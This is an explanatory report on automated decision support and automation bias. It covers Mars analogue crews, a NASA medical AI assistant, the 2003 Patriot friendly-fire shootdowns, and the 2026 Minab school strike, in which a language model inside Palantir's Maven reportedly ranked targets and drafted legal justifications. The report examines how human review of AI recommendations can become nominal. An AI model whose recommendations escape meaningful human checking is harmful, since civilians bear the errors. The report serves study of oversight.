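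Distance forces mission control to delegate to the crew, but not necessarily to a machine. The argument for a machine is that the crew may not know enough. Each crew has a medical officer, but *Using supraglottic airways by paramedics for airway management in analogue microgravity increases speed and success of ventilation* describes the officer's practical training as minimal and cites an estimate of one major medical event in a 900-day mission. The medical officer may also be the patient, as the health-technology company Ejenta notes in *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*.

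### Mars-500 and SIRIUS

Since nobody has flown to Mars, researchers have isolated volunteers in mock spacecraft to learn how a crew behaves when it has to manage itself. The longest such experiment was Mars-500, at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow. The institute later used the same chambers for SIRIUS, a series of simulated flights to the Moon. Because humans made all the decisions, the studies provide evidence about isolation and authority but not about AI.

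| Study | Dates | Length | Crew | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-500 | June 2010 – November 2011 | 520 days | 6 men | Up to 20 minutes |
| SIRIUS-17 | October – November 2017 | 17 days | 3 women, 3 men | 5 minutes |
| SIRIUS-19 | March – July 2019 | 120 days | 3 women, 3 men | 5 minutes |
| SIRIUS-21 | November 2021 – July 2022 | 240 or 254 days (accounts differ) | 6, later 5 | Up to 5 minutes |

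The Mars-500 crew of three Russians, two Europeans and one Chinese volunteer took all their supplies in with them and simulated a landing halfway through. The organisers also staged a complete loss of communications. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) report in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* that over time the crew told mission control less about their problems and needs and made more decisions on their own, because they had found that they could solve problems themselves without harming the mission's programme. But mission control sometimes lacked the information to make good decisions or give practical advice. Mistrust grew, particularly during and after the simulated blackout. Both sides became dissatisfied with their contacts and began to act on assumptions about each other.

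The same researchers looked for what they call "detachment" in SIRIUS-19. The crew and mission control could telephone each other without delay in the first and last ten days; in between, every message took five minutes to arrive. Their calls fell from 320, totalling 11 hours, in the first ten days to 34, totalling 1 hour and 17 minutes, in the last ten. The crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week near the end, and the crew mentioned problems and made requests less often. Contact rose again only around the simulated landing. Mission control sent 1,035 text messages, mostly formal instructions, and received 145.

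The drop in phone calls is the most informative of these results because delay cannot directly explain it. The crew hardly used the fast line after it came back, which suggests that restoring a link does not automatically restore the old relationship with the people at the other end. The crew may also have called less because it had fewer questions in its last week than when it was learning its equipment.

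Evidence of conflict inside the crews is mixed. In SIRIUS-19, the researchers asked crew members whom they would choose to work with and spend free time with. The cohesion score for work rose from 0.56 to 0.67 in the first weeks and stayed there. The score for leisure fell from 0.78 to 0.56 after four of the six had "landed" without the other two, and some members began to look isolated. With only six people, a few changed answers could produce either shift. Supolkina and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, SFINCSS-99, in which crew members got along badly and one of them left the chambers midway.

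### Self-government or erosion

There is good reason to think these crews were governing themselves well. They asked mission control less as they learned more, did mostly routine work, and made contact again when the landing gave them a difficult task. A crew that had simply turned against mission control would have had little reason to resume contact. In SIRIUS-19, the crew members also became more willing to work with one another.

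The case for erosion depends on the crews' reduced communication with mission control. Mission control can support a crew's independent decisions only if it hears about them, and the Mars-500 controllers sometimes could not tell what was happening on board. Supolkina and colleagues suggest that mental exhaustion from confinement may also have reduced communication. They also warn of groupthink, in which a close group protects its agreement instead of testing its ideas. One exhausted person can matter a great deal in such a small group. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* reports that the man with the highest stress ratings and the worst sleep in Mars-500 was the only one whose performance on a vigilance test suffered.

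Message counts cannot show whether a crew is solving its problems or hiding them. If a crew stops mentioning a faulty pump, the count falls by the same amount whether the crew has repaired the pump or is hiding the fault. To tell the difference, researchers would need an independent list of what went wrong on board to compare with the crew's reports. They would also need to judge the quality of the crew's decisions. Supolkina and colleagues analysed words, voices and faces instead.

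Both readings are probably right about different parts of the job. The crews seem to have taken over daily operations competently but become worse at keeping mission control informed. The poorer communication would matter most for decisions mission control still had to make, such as whether to cancel a landing. Mission planners could address this without taking back any authority, by agreeing before launch on which problems the crew must report even after solving them.

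This evidence comes from very few crews. Because crew members influence one another, the six-person Mars-500 crew is closer to one observation than to six. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress in spaceflight analog environments* pooled five NASA and SIRIUS campaigns and still had only 64 participants. The organisers also selected people likely to cope, and nobody in the SIRIUS studies that Supolkina and colleagues analysed scored high on anxiety. The participants are therefore a fair model for astronauts but a poor one for the residents of a town cut off by a flood.

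None of these volunteers was really beyond rescue, either. *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement* reports that Mars-500 had emergency protocols that nobody needed to use. *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission* records that one woman withdrew early because of an injury. A crew halfway to Mars could not send her home. The chamber experiments cannot show whether real danger would make people value outside advice more or convince them that only those on board understand their situation.

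### The NASA–Google medical assistant

An onboard AI system could give a crew expert advice without waiting for a reply from Earth. In August 2025 Jim Kelly, a Google vice president, described one such system, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*. It is meant to help a medical officer diagnose and treat a crewmate when doctors on Earth are out of reach. It accepts speech, text and images, takes the patient's history, guides a physical examination, lists possible diagnoses with the tests that would distinguish them, and proposes a plan of care. On the scale of automation this is decision support, because the officer makes the decision.

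NASA's researchers tested the assistant with a kind of exam used in medical schools, in which assessors watch a candidate handle a simulated patient and mark each part of the consultation. Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation*. A volunteer played the medical officer and worked through three cases with the assistant, which ran on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. Three physicians, one of them also an astronaut, gave the assistant 88 percent for an ankle injury, 80 percent for ear pain and 74 percent for flank pain.

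These figures are marks for a whole consultation, although Jacobs reported them as "diagnostic accuracy". An earlier version of the test by Nelson and colleagues had separate components for the introduction, history, physical examination, clinical reasoning, treatment and communication. A candidate could recommend the wrong drug and still earn a good mark by asking sensible questions politely. Nelson and colleagues say in their conference abstract that the assistant did better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes had trouble with complex cases. Weaker treatment advice is a problem for a Mars crew, which would have to act on it before a doctor could correct it.

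The physicians' marks correlated strongly, with coefficients between 0.74 and almost 1. This means the physicians tended to rate the same things higher or lower, but their actual marks could still have differed. Two physicians' marks would correlate perfectly even if one always marked 20 points below the other.

Three cases are too few to estimate how often the assistant would fail, and none of the conditions normally requires action within minutes, as cardiac arrest does. Nelson and colleagues give no scores for the alternatives a crew would have: a medical officer working alone, with a printed manual, or with a doctor whose answers take 40 minutes to arrive. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably score higher, but a higher score on the same cases would not address these limitations.

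The test also measured the quality of the advice but not whether a tired officer would notice when it was wrong. An officer with minimal training has little knowledge to check the advice against, so automation bias could turn decision support into delegation in practice. If crews already consult Earth less as they grow confident, an assistant that answers at once may give them another reason not to call. But it could also draft the kind of reports that the Mars-500 crew stopped sending. No one appears to have tested either possibility in a long isolation experiment.

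In May 2026 NASA still classed the assistant as a proof of concept. Le (2026) reports in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* that the team had connected it to a portable ultrasound scanner and used the two together in a simulated space mission. Ejenta, a partner in the project, describes a demonstration in which the assistant guided a person acting as medical officer through a case of flank pain, including a scan for a kidney stone. Ejenta says NASA does not use the prototype for operational decisions.

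Developers have also made a version that works without a connection to Earth, which any Mars crew would need. In June, Tarre (2026) reported in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* that NASA was testing this version with the software company Red Hat. Red Hat says the software runs on a ground-based twin of a computer aboard the International Space Station, and writes of a "final push" to the station itself. Ejenta, however, says NASA is not developing in-flight software. Both companies have an interest in the project's success, so Ejenta's more modest description is safer to rely on.

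By late October 2026, Google and NASA were also building a robot to work alongside the assistant. It would fetch equipment and might help with simple scans, while a human medical officer would stay in charge of diagnosis and treatment. In early laboratory trials, the robot found and moved a medical bag 85 percent of the time, according to TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions*. A crewmate can do this task without training.

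## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, some of the soldiers operating Patriot batteries had a minute or less to decide whether to fire, and could not get an answer from headquarters in that time. Within two weeks, Patriot crews shot down a British bomber and an American fighter, killing three airmen, and another American fighter fired on a Patriot battery.

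Patriot's software applied criteria programmed by engineers rather than learned from data. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a modern system would misidentify an aircraft, but better evidence of what happens to people who supervise a weapon that is nearly always right. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the spread of modern AI into many kinds of military work is a more urgent problem than earlier, more limited weapons like Patriot.

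### How a battery decides to fire

A battery's radar detects an object and follows its path, known as a track. The software compares the track's characteristics with stored criteria. These characteristics include its flight profile and whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The crew see a symbol for the type of aircraft or missile the object appears to be. If the track counts as hostile and the rules of engagement allow it, the battery can launch an interceptor, which the crew can still abort in flight.

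In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thought automatic mode gave operators too few chances to intervene. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the mode's logic to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where a track was much more likely to be a friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

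That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army left the war very confident in the results, and by 2003 it was teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, accepted that heavy missile attacks would require this kind of design. But in the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

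### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second Tornado began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

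The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the aircraft's IFF transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Like Perimeter, the battery's software treated the absence of a signal as evidence of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also sends no signal.

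The crew had almost no other way to check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link showing the wider airspace. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) argues that this voice relay was too slow for the crew to ask about an incoming missile. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would have made no difference if the power fault disabled the whole transponder.

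Press reports at first partly blamed the airmen. In July 2003 Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, but that whoever wrote them had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

The crew had about one minute according to the board, but less than 10 seconds according to a 2007 report by Hawley. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time available and the time the crew took. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But for the crew, waiting meant risking their lives if the missile was real.

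The board lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to battalion headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) reported this as "autonomous mode", which is easy to misread as automatic fire. The board describes a crew who had to decide whether to engage and who launched the missile themselves. Hawley associates both shootdowns with the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and implies that batteries were already using it when the Tornado was lost. Both accounts could be true if the battery was set to engage ballistic missiles automatically but left anti-radiation missiles to the crew. No published finding establishes how the battery was set, but the evidence that a person fired is strong. A rule requiring human approval for every shot, like those proposed for AI-assisted targeting, would therefore probably not have saved the Tornado. Unlike Stanislav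 Petrov, the crew had no second instrument with which to check the system's classification.

### The F-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before each launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, had written home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main worries, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April he was flying back to his aircraft carrier when a battery near Karbala reported an Iraqi missile. The command centre classified it as a missile too. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to an official summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004),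 these matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

Their confidence was justified only if the two reports were independent. As an invented example, suppose a track has a 1 in 100 chance of being a real missile, and each battery recognises every real missile but mistakes 5 percent of other tracks for missiles. One report raises the chance to about 17 percent, and a second independent report raises it to about 80 percent. If the second battery would always repeat the first one's mistakes, the chance stays at about 17 percent. Two batteries with similar software in the same crowded airspace could easily make the same mistake.

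According to the official summary, the command centre ordered two missiles launched. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system would engage without a further command once a launcher was ready. Hawley's version is more specific and explains how an order to prepare could later appear in a summary as an order to fire. It is the best evidence that the F-18 was lost in automatic mode. The standby procedure had added a human decision, but the director made it without understanding that it would allow the system to fire.

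Accounts also differ on what was on the screen. The official summary says that operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor used its own seeker to look for the supposed missile and found the jet instead. If Hawley is right, a working IFF transponder might not have protected White, because the crew were not aiming at his aircraft.

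### The F-16

In the third incident, which came between the other two, an F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery. According to a press account reprinted by the AI Incident Database, he had received a warning that a radar had targeted him and assumed the radar was an enemy's. The account also says that Patriot operators saw spurious ballistic missiles on their displays and wondered whether the computer had invented them, but it does not establish what this battery's crew saw before the attack. Press reports in March 2003, citing US officials, said that the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover from Iraqi artillery fire, which would have left nobody at the console to stop it from firing.

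The F-16 pilot had full control of his weapon and still made much the same mistake as the Patriot crews. He had an automated warning, little time, and no reliable way to check whose radar it was. The Defense Science Board found that information was poorly shared throughout the air-defence network. Major systems could not reliably exchange tracks or match tracks of the same object, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a problem already seen in training exercises.

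### Two in eleven, or one in twenty thousand

In an Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that friendly fire made up 18 percent of Patriot engagements. This figure is based on 11 engagements by US units, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. It excludes the F-16 incident because the battery did not fire. The figure is imprecise because there are so few cases. If the engagements were independent trials, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent.

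Eighteen percent of Patriot's targets were friendly, but that figure does not measure the danger to each flight. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, though many of those sorties probably never came within range of a battery.

Both figures can be right because real missiles were so rare. Suppose the software detected every missile and misclassified only 1 in 10,000 friendly sorties as missiles. In this war it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles into the same traffic, fewer than 1 in 200 alarms would have been false. Crews had learned a level of trust that was reasonable for the heavy attack they had trained for but dangerous when so few missiles were fired. The Defense Science Board likewise called Patriot's operating philosophy a poor match for the conditions.

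Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, batteries held fire on six more because of where those missiles were expected to land. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets. The interceptions are still good evidence for automating defence against ballistic missiles. Even Hawley favours a high level of automation against a mass attack, in which operators approving each shot could be overwhelmed. But the interceptions are much weaker evidence for letting the same software identify targets in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

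### Why the crews could not supervise the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how crews had come to trust the automation absolutely. He described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

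Hawley concluded that the Army had changed the operators' job without preparing them for the new one. As the software took over more of the work, operators went from controlling engagements to supervising them. Supervising takes more expertise, because the operator has to know how the software classifies a track and recognise when it may be wrong. But automation also takes away the practice that builds this expertise. Operators who rarely handle an engagement themselves are slower to notice a problem and take over. Simulators help only partly, because the unusual situations that most need a human are the hardest to rehearse.

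The Army made this worse after 1991 by cutting training and putting less experienced people in the crews. It taught what its own inquiry called "rote drills" and judged crews ready when they could perform them. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but training did not cover this, and an operator who does not know that the system makes such mistakes has no reason to look for them. On this account, the Army had taught its crews automation bias. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

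Hawley had a stake in the findings, since he had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode and the 2003 losses proved him right. But he gave that warning before the events, and both the Defense Science Board and the British board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Nobody has demonstrated that a more skilled crew would have held fire. The argument that it would have is strongest for the F-18, where a director who knew his batteries' mode would have known what "ready" meant. It is weaker for the Tornado, because that crew lacked information as well as skill.

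### Taking the decision back

After the F-18 loss, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed specific permission for each engagement, and getting it often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm only because no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

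The Defense Science Board recommended fixing IFF, improving the links between systems and giving operators more control. The Army revised the software and tried out a new coordination centre, so that two people in a van would no longer make the decision to fire. In a 2006 test of these changes, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too common. Hawley's team thought the crews were too poorly trained for the test to be a fair trial of the new centre. By 2017 instructors were using cases like the 2003 incidents and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. The British board's reviewer asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

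No one was punished for shooting down the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young operators responsible. Hawley traced their mistakes to choices that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, but his study was meant to find remedies and did not blame any of them.

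## AI-assisted targeting and the Minab school strike, 2026

In 2003 a Patriot crew had about a minute to judge one object on a screen. The US Central Command (Centcom) planners who prepared the opening of the war against Iran in February 2026 faced no incoming missile, but they had far more decisions to make. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, where on 28 February two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

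Centcom prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. Maven recommends targets and people decide whether to strike them, which makes it decision support on the scale of automation. The main question about Minab is how much deciding those people did.

### From sensor data to a list of targets

Maven grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up targeting with AI. Google was its first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes two main innovations. Contractors trained computer-vision algorithms on drone and satellite images to detect objects such as vehicles, and Palantir built a single display that combines many sources of data.

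Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) and a Bloomberg investigation, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), together describe roughly the following sequence for how the system worked by 2026.

1. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals.
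2. The software classifies possible targets.
3. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and embedded in Maven, ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.
4. Maven recommends weapons and assembles plans for groups of strikes.
5. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the results, and launch crews fire.

People also work at the start of the process, maintaining the intelligence records that go into Maven. A reviewer at the last step is therefore partly checking her colleagues' old entries, which now come with a rank and a draft legal argument.

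In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Accounts differ on how much it contributed to the first day's strikes. Military Times writes that it generated hundreds of strike coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Neither reports how many suggestions the reviewers rejected, and that number would be better evidence of human control than the number they accepted.

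Military Times also cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. This error rate is a serious weakness when the target is a camouflaged vehicle, but it probably mattered less at Minab, where the military had recorded the building's position years earlier.

### How the school stayed on the list

The United States has published no findings on the events that led to the strike. The Pentagon says only that the incident is still under investigation. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who worked on its internal inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg. The rest comes from other press reports and from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that reported in September 2026.

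| Link in the chain | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| The target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials; the UN mission also found that the US had not updated its intelligence |
| An analyst's 2019 note about changes to the site never reached the database | Unnamed officials |
| Targeting staff used old satellite pictures | Press reports |
| The order for a massive first strike shortened the time for checking targets | Unnamed officials |
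| No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence | Unnamed officials |
| The US did not do enough to verify that the building was a military target | The UN mission |

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and each had its own entrance. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

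At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder, which draws on the same reporting as the Los Angeles Times. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Quarantelli had described the same kind of failure in hospitals during disasters.

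The age of the imagery may not fully explain the strike. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. But imagery that old would date from early 2019, and the commercial image from 2018 already shows a playground. Either the military's imagery was older than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it. Newer imagery would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

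Most of the staff most likely to ask whether a building was still in military use were gone. After an American drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to map civilians near a target and suggest ways to strike it with less danger to them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of these teams, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon document showing that the central office for this work shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

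Reviews by these teams were routine but not compulsory. Officials say the Minab strike did not get one because of the cuts and because of a decision to keep the team out of planning, but they do not know whether a review would have caught the error. Target vetting, a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, was also optional, and no public account establishes whether Centcom used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven before running the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, so the shortage of skilled people began well before Hegseth's cuts.

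According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead described a building with an outdated label. Both accounts could be true, since a commander might be expected at a supposed naval headquarters. But the UN mission's account involves a failure to check a recent report about a person, which correcting an old database entry might not have prevented.

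The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In the mission's view, this rules out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the compound next door.

### Reconciling the death tolls

Iranian state media put the number of dead at Minab at 168. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that the UN mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two American strikes that day. Of these, 22 died in the other strike, on a sports complex in Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, which matches the figure in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). However, The Straits Times describes the 22 people in Lamerd as killed or injured, which makes the subtraction less certain.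 No published account explains the difference of 12 between the UN and Iranian figures for Minab.

The number of children is easier to settle. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites an early Iranian announcement that gives "at least 110" schoolchildren, but the 66 boys and 54 girls it lists add up to 120. The announcement also lists 26 teachers and four parents, which brings the total to 150. Four days later the authorities published pictures of 119 children. The UN mission's figure is about 120, and Bloomberg's is at least 123. The evidence best supports a toll of at least 156 dead, about 120 of them children.

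### Whether AI was to blame

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

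Palantir could be right that the software worked as designed, and the officials could also be right that reliance on it contributed to the strike. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added functions to Maven after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If these functions were new, the version that Centcom used in February probably could not do what some of its staff expected. This would be an unusual case of automation bias, in which staff relied on a check that the software did not perform.

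Several people with military experience have blamed humans instead. Former officials told Semafor that people had fed Maven outdated information. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, thought the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates it was given, though he had no inside knowledge. In October 2026 David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

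Petraeus is probably right, and no published evidence suggests that software ordered the strike. But a person can make the final decision on every target and still add very little to what the software recommends. The error came from outdated human data, but that does not rule out a role for the AI. Maven received the school's record with its old classification and recommended the school as a target for the first day. A wrong database entry does no harm until someone plans to act on it, and Maven's ranking may have made this forgotten entry an urgent target.

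The evidence for overreliance is still thin. It comes from a small group of unnamed officials, and most later articles repeat what they told Bloomberg. Military officials may find it convenient to blame software, and Palantir has a commercial reason to deny fault. The inquiry's full report might resolve whether reviewers relied too heavily on Maven if it includes the system's records of what they opened, how long they spent and what they changed.

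### What approval means at a thousand targets a day

A rough calculation shows how little time such a list can leave for checking. It is an illustration and does not reconstruct Centcom's actual process. Suppose that each reviewer works 12 hours a day, or 720 minutes, and does nothing else. If R reviewers have D days to check T targets, the time for each target is

720 × R × D / T minutes

The table applies this to 1,000 targets and to teams of ten and one, the sizes of Centcom's civilian-protection team before and after the cuts. The numbers of days are invented, because no public account gives the time available.

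| Reviewers | Days available | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 72 minutes |
| 10 | 1 | 7.2 minutes |
| 1 | 10 | 7.2 minutes |
| 1 | 1 | 43 seconds |

Cutting the team from ten people to one reduces the review time per target as much as cutting the schedule from ten days to one. Doing both reduces it a hundredfold. In 43 seconds, a reviewer can read an entry and confirm that it is labeled "military". Seven minutes might be enough to look at a recent satellite picture or search for the address online, and either would probably have revealed the school. In 72 minutes, she could start to map the people living nearby.

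Centcom had other analysts and lawyers, so the real time per target may have been much longer. It may also have checked many of the targets months before the war. The calculation is more useful for estimating how long a minimum check would have taken. Five minutes for each of 1,000 targets comes to about 83 hours, which even the one-person team could have completed in a week of 12-hour days if somebody had asked for it a week ahead.

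Adding reviewers helps only if they have new information to examine. A lawyer can correctly judge that a naval headquarters is a lawful target, but if the file mislabels a school as a naval headquarters, she will approve an attack on a school. Every later reviewer who relies on the same file repeats the mistake, so half a dozen people may review the strike without any of them checking what the building is.

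Commanders could test whether reviewers catch errors by hiding a few known ones in a practice list during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers find. Rejection rates alone do not show this. If reviewers almost never reject a recommendation, the recommendations may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving them without checking them properly. A statement that humans keep the final decision does not show which is true.

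### Early Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single case and cannot show whether AI-assisted targeting generally kills more civilians. Airwars tried to examine a longer record in a study published in November 2026. It compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when American forces introduced Maven's computer vision there, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The figures below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary by the small website Bot Mutiny of the version of the study that The Intercept published.

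| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are due to the increase in strikes, and about 19 are due to more deaths per strike.

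The change in the share of harmful strikes is less certain. The reported proportions are equivalent to about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. If the strikes were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so chance could explain the change.

Other changes made at about the same time could each have raised the number of deaths even without Maven. In 2017 the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and relaxed a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Airwars also cannot tell which strikes used AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

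*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version for The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, but the comparison could not have detected a modest improvement, which the looser rules might have hidden. Maven could also have increased civilian deaths without making any single strike less accurate, because one of its purposes was to find more targets. A comparison of deaths per strike would miss that increase.

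The early software was certainly unreliable. Manson reports that the first models detected less than 30 percent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, whose drone footage had been used to train the models. (Colin Carroll, who ran the programme's integration work, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.)

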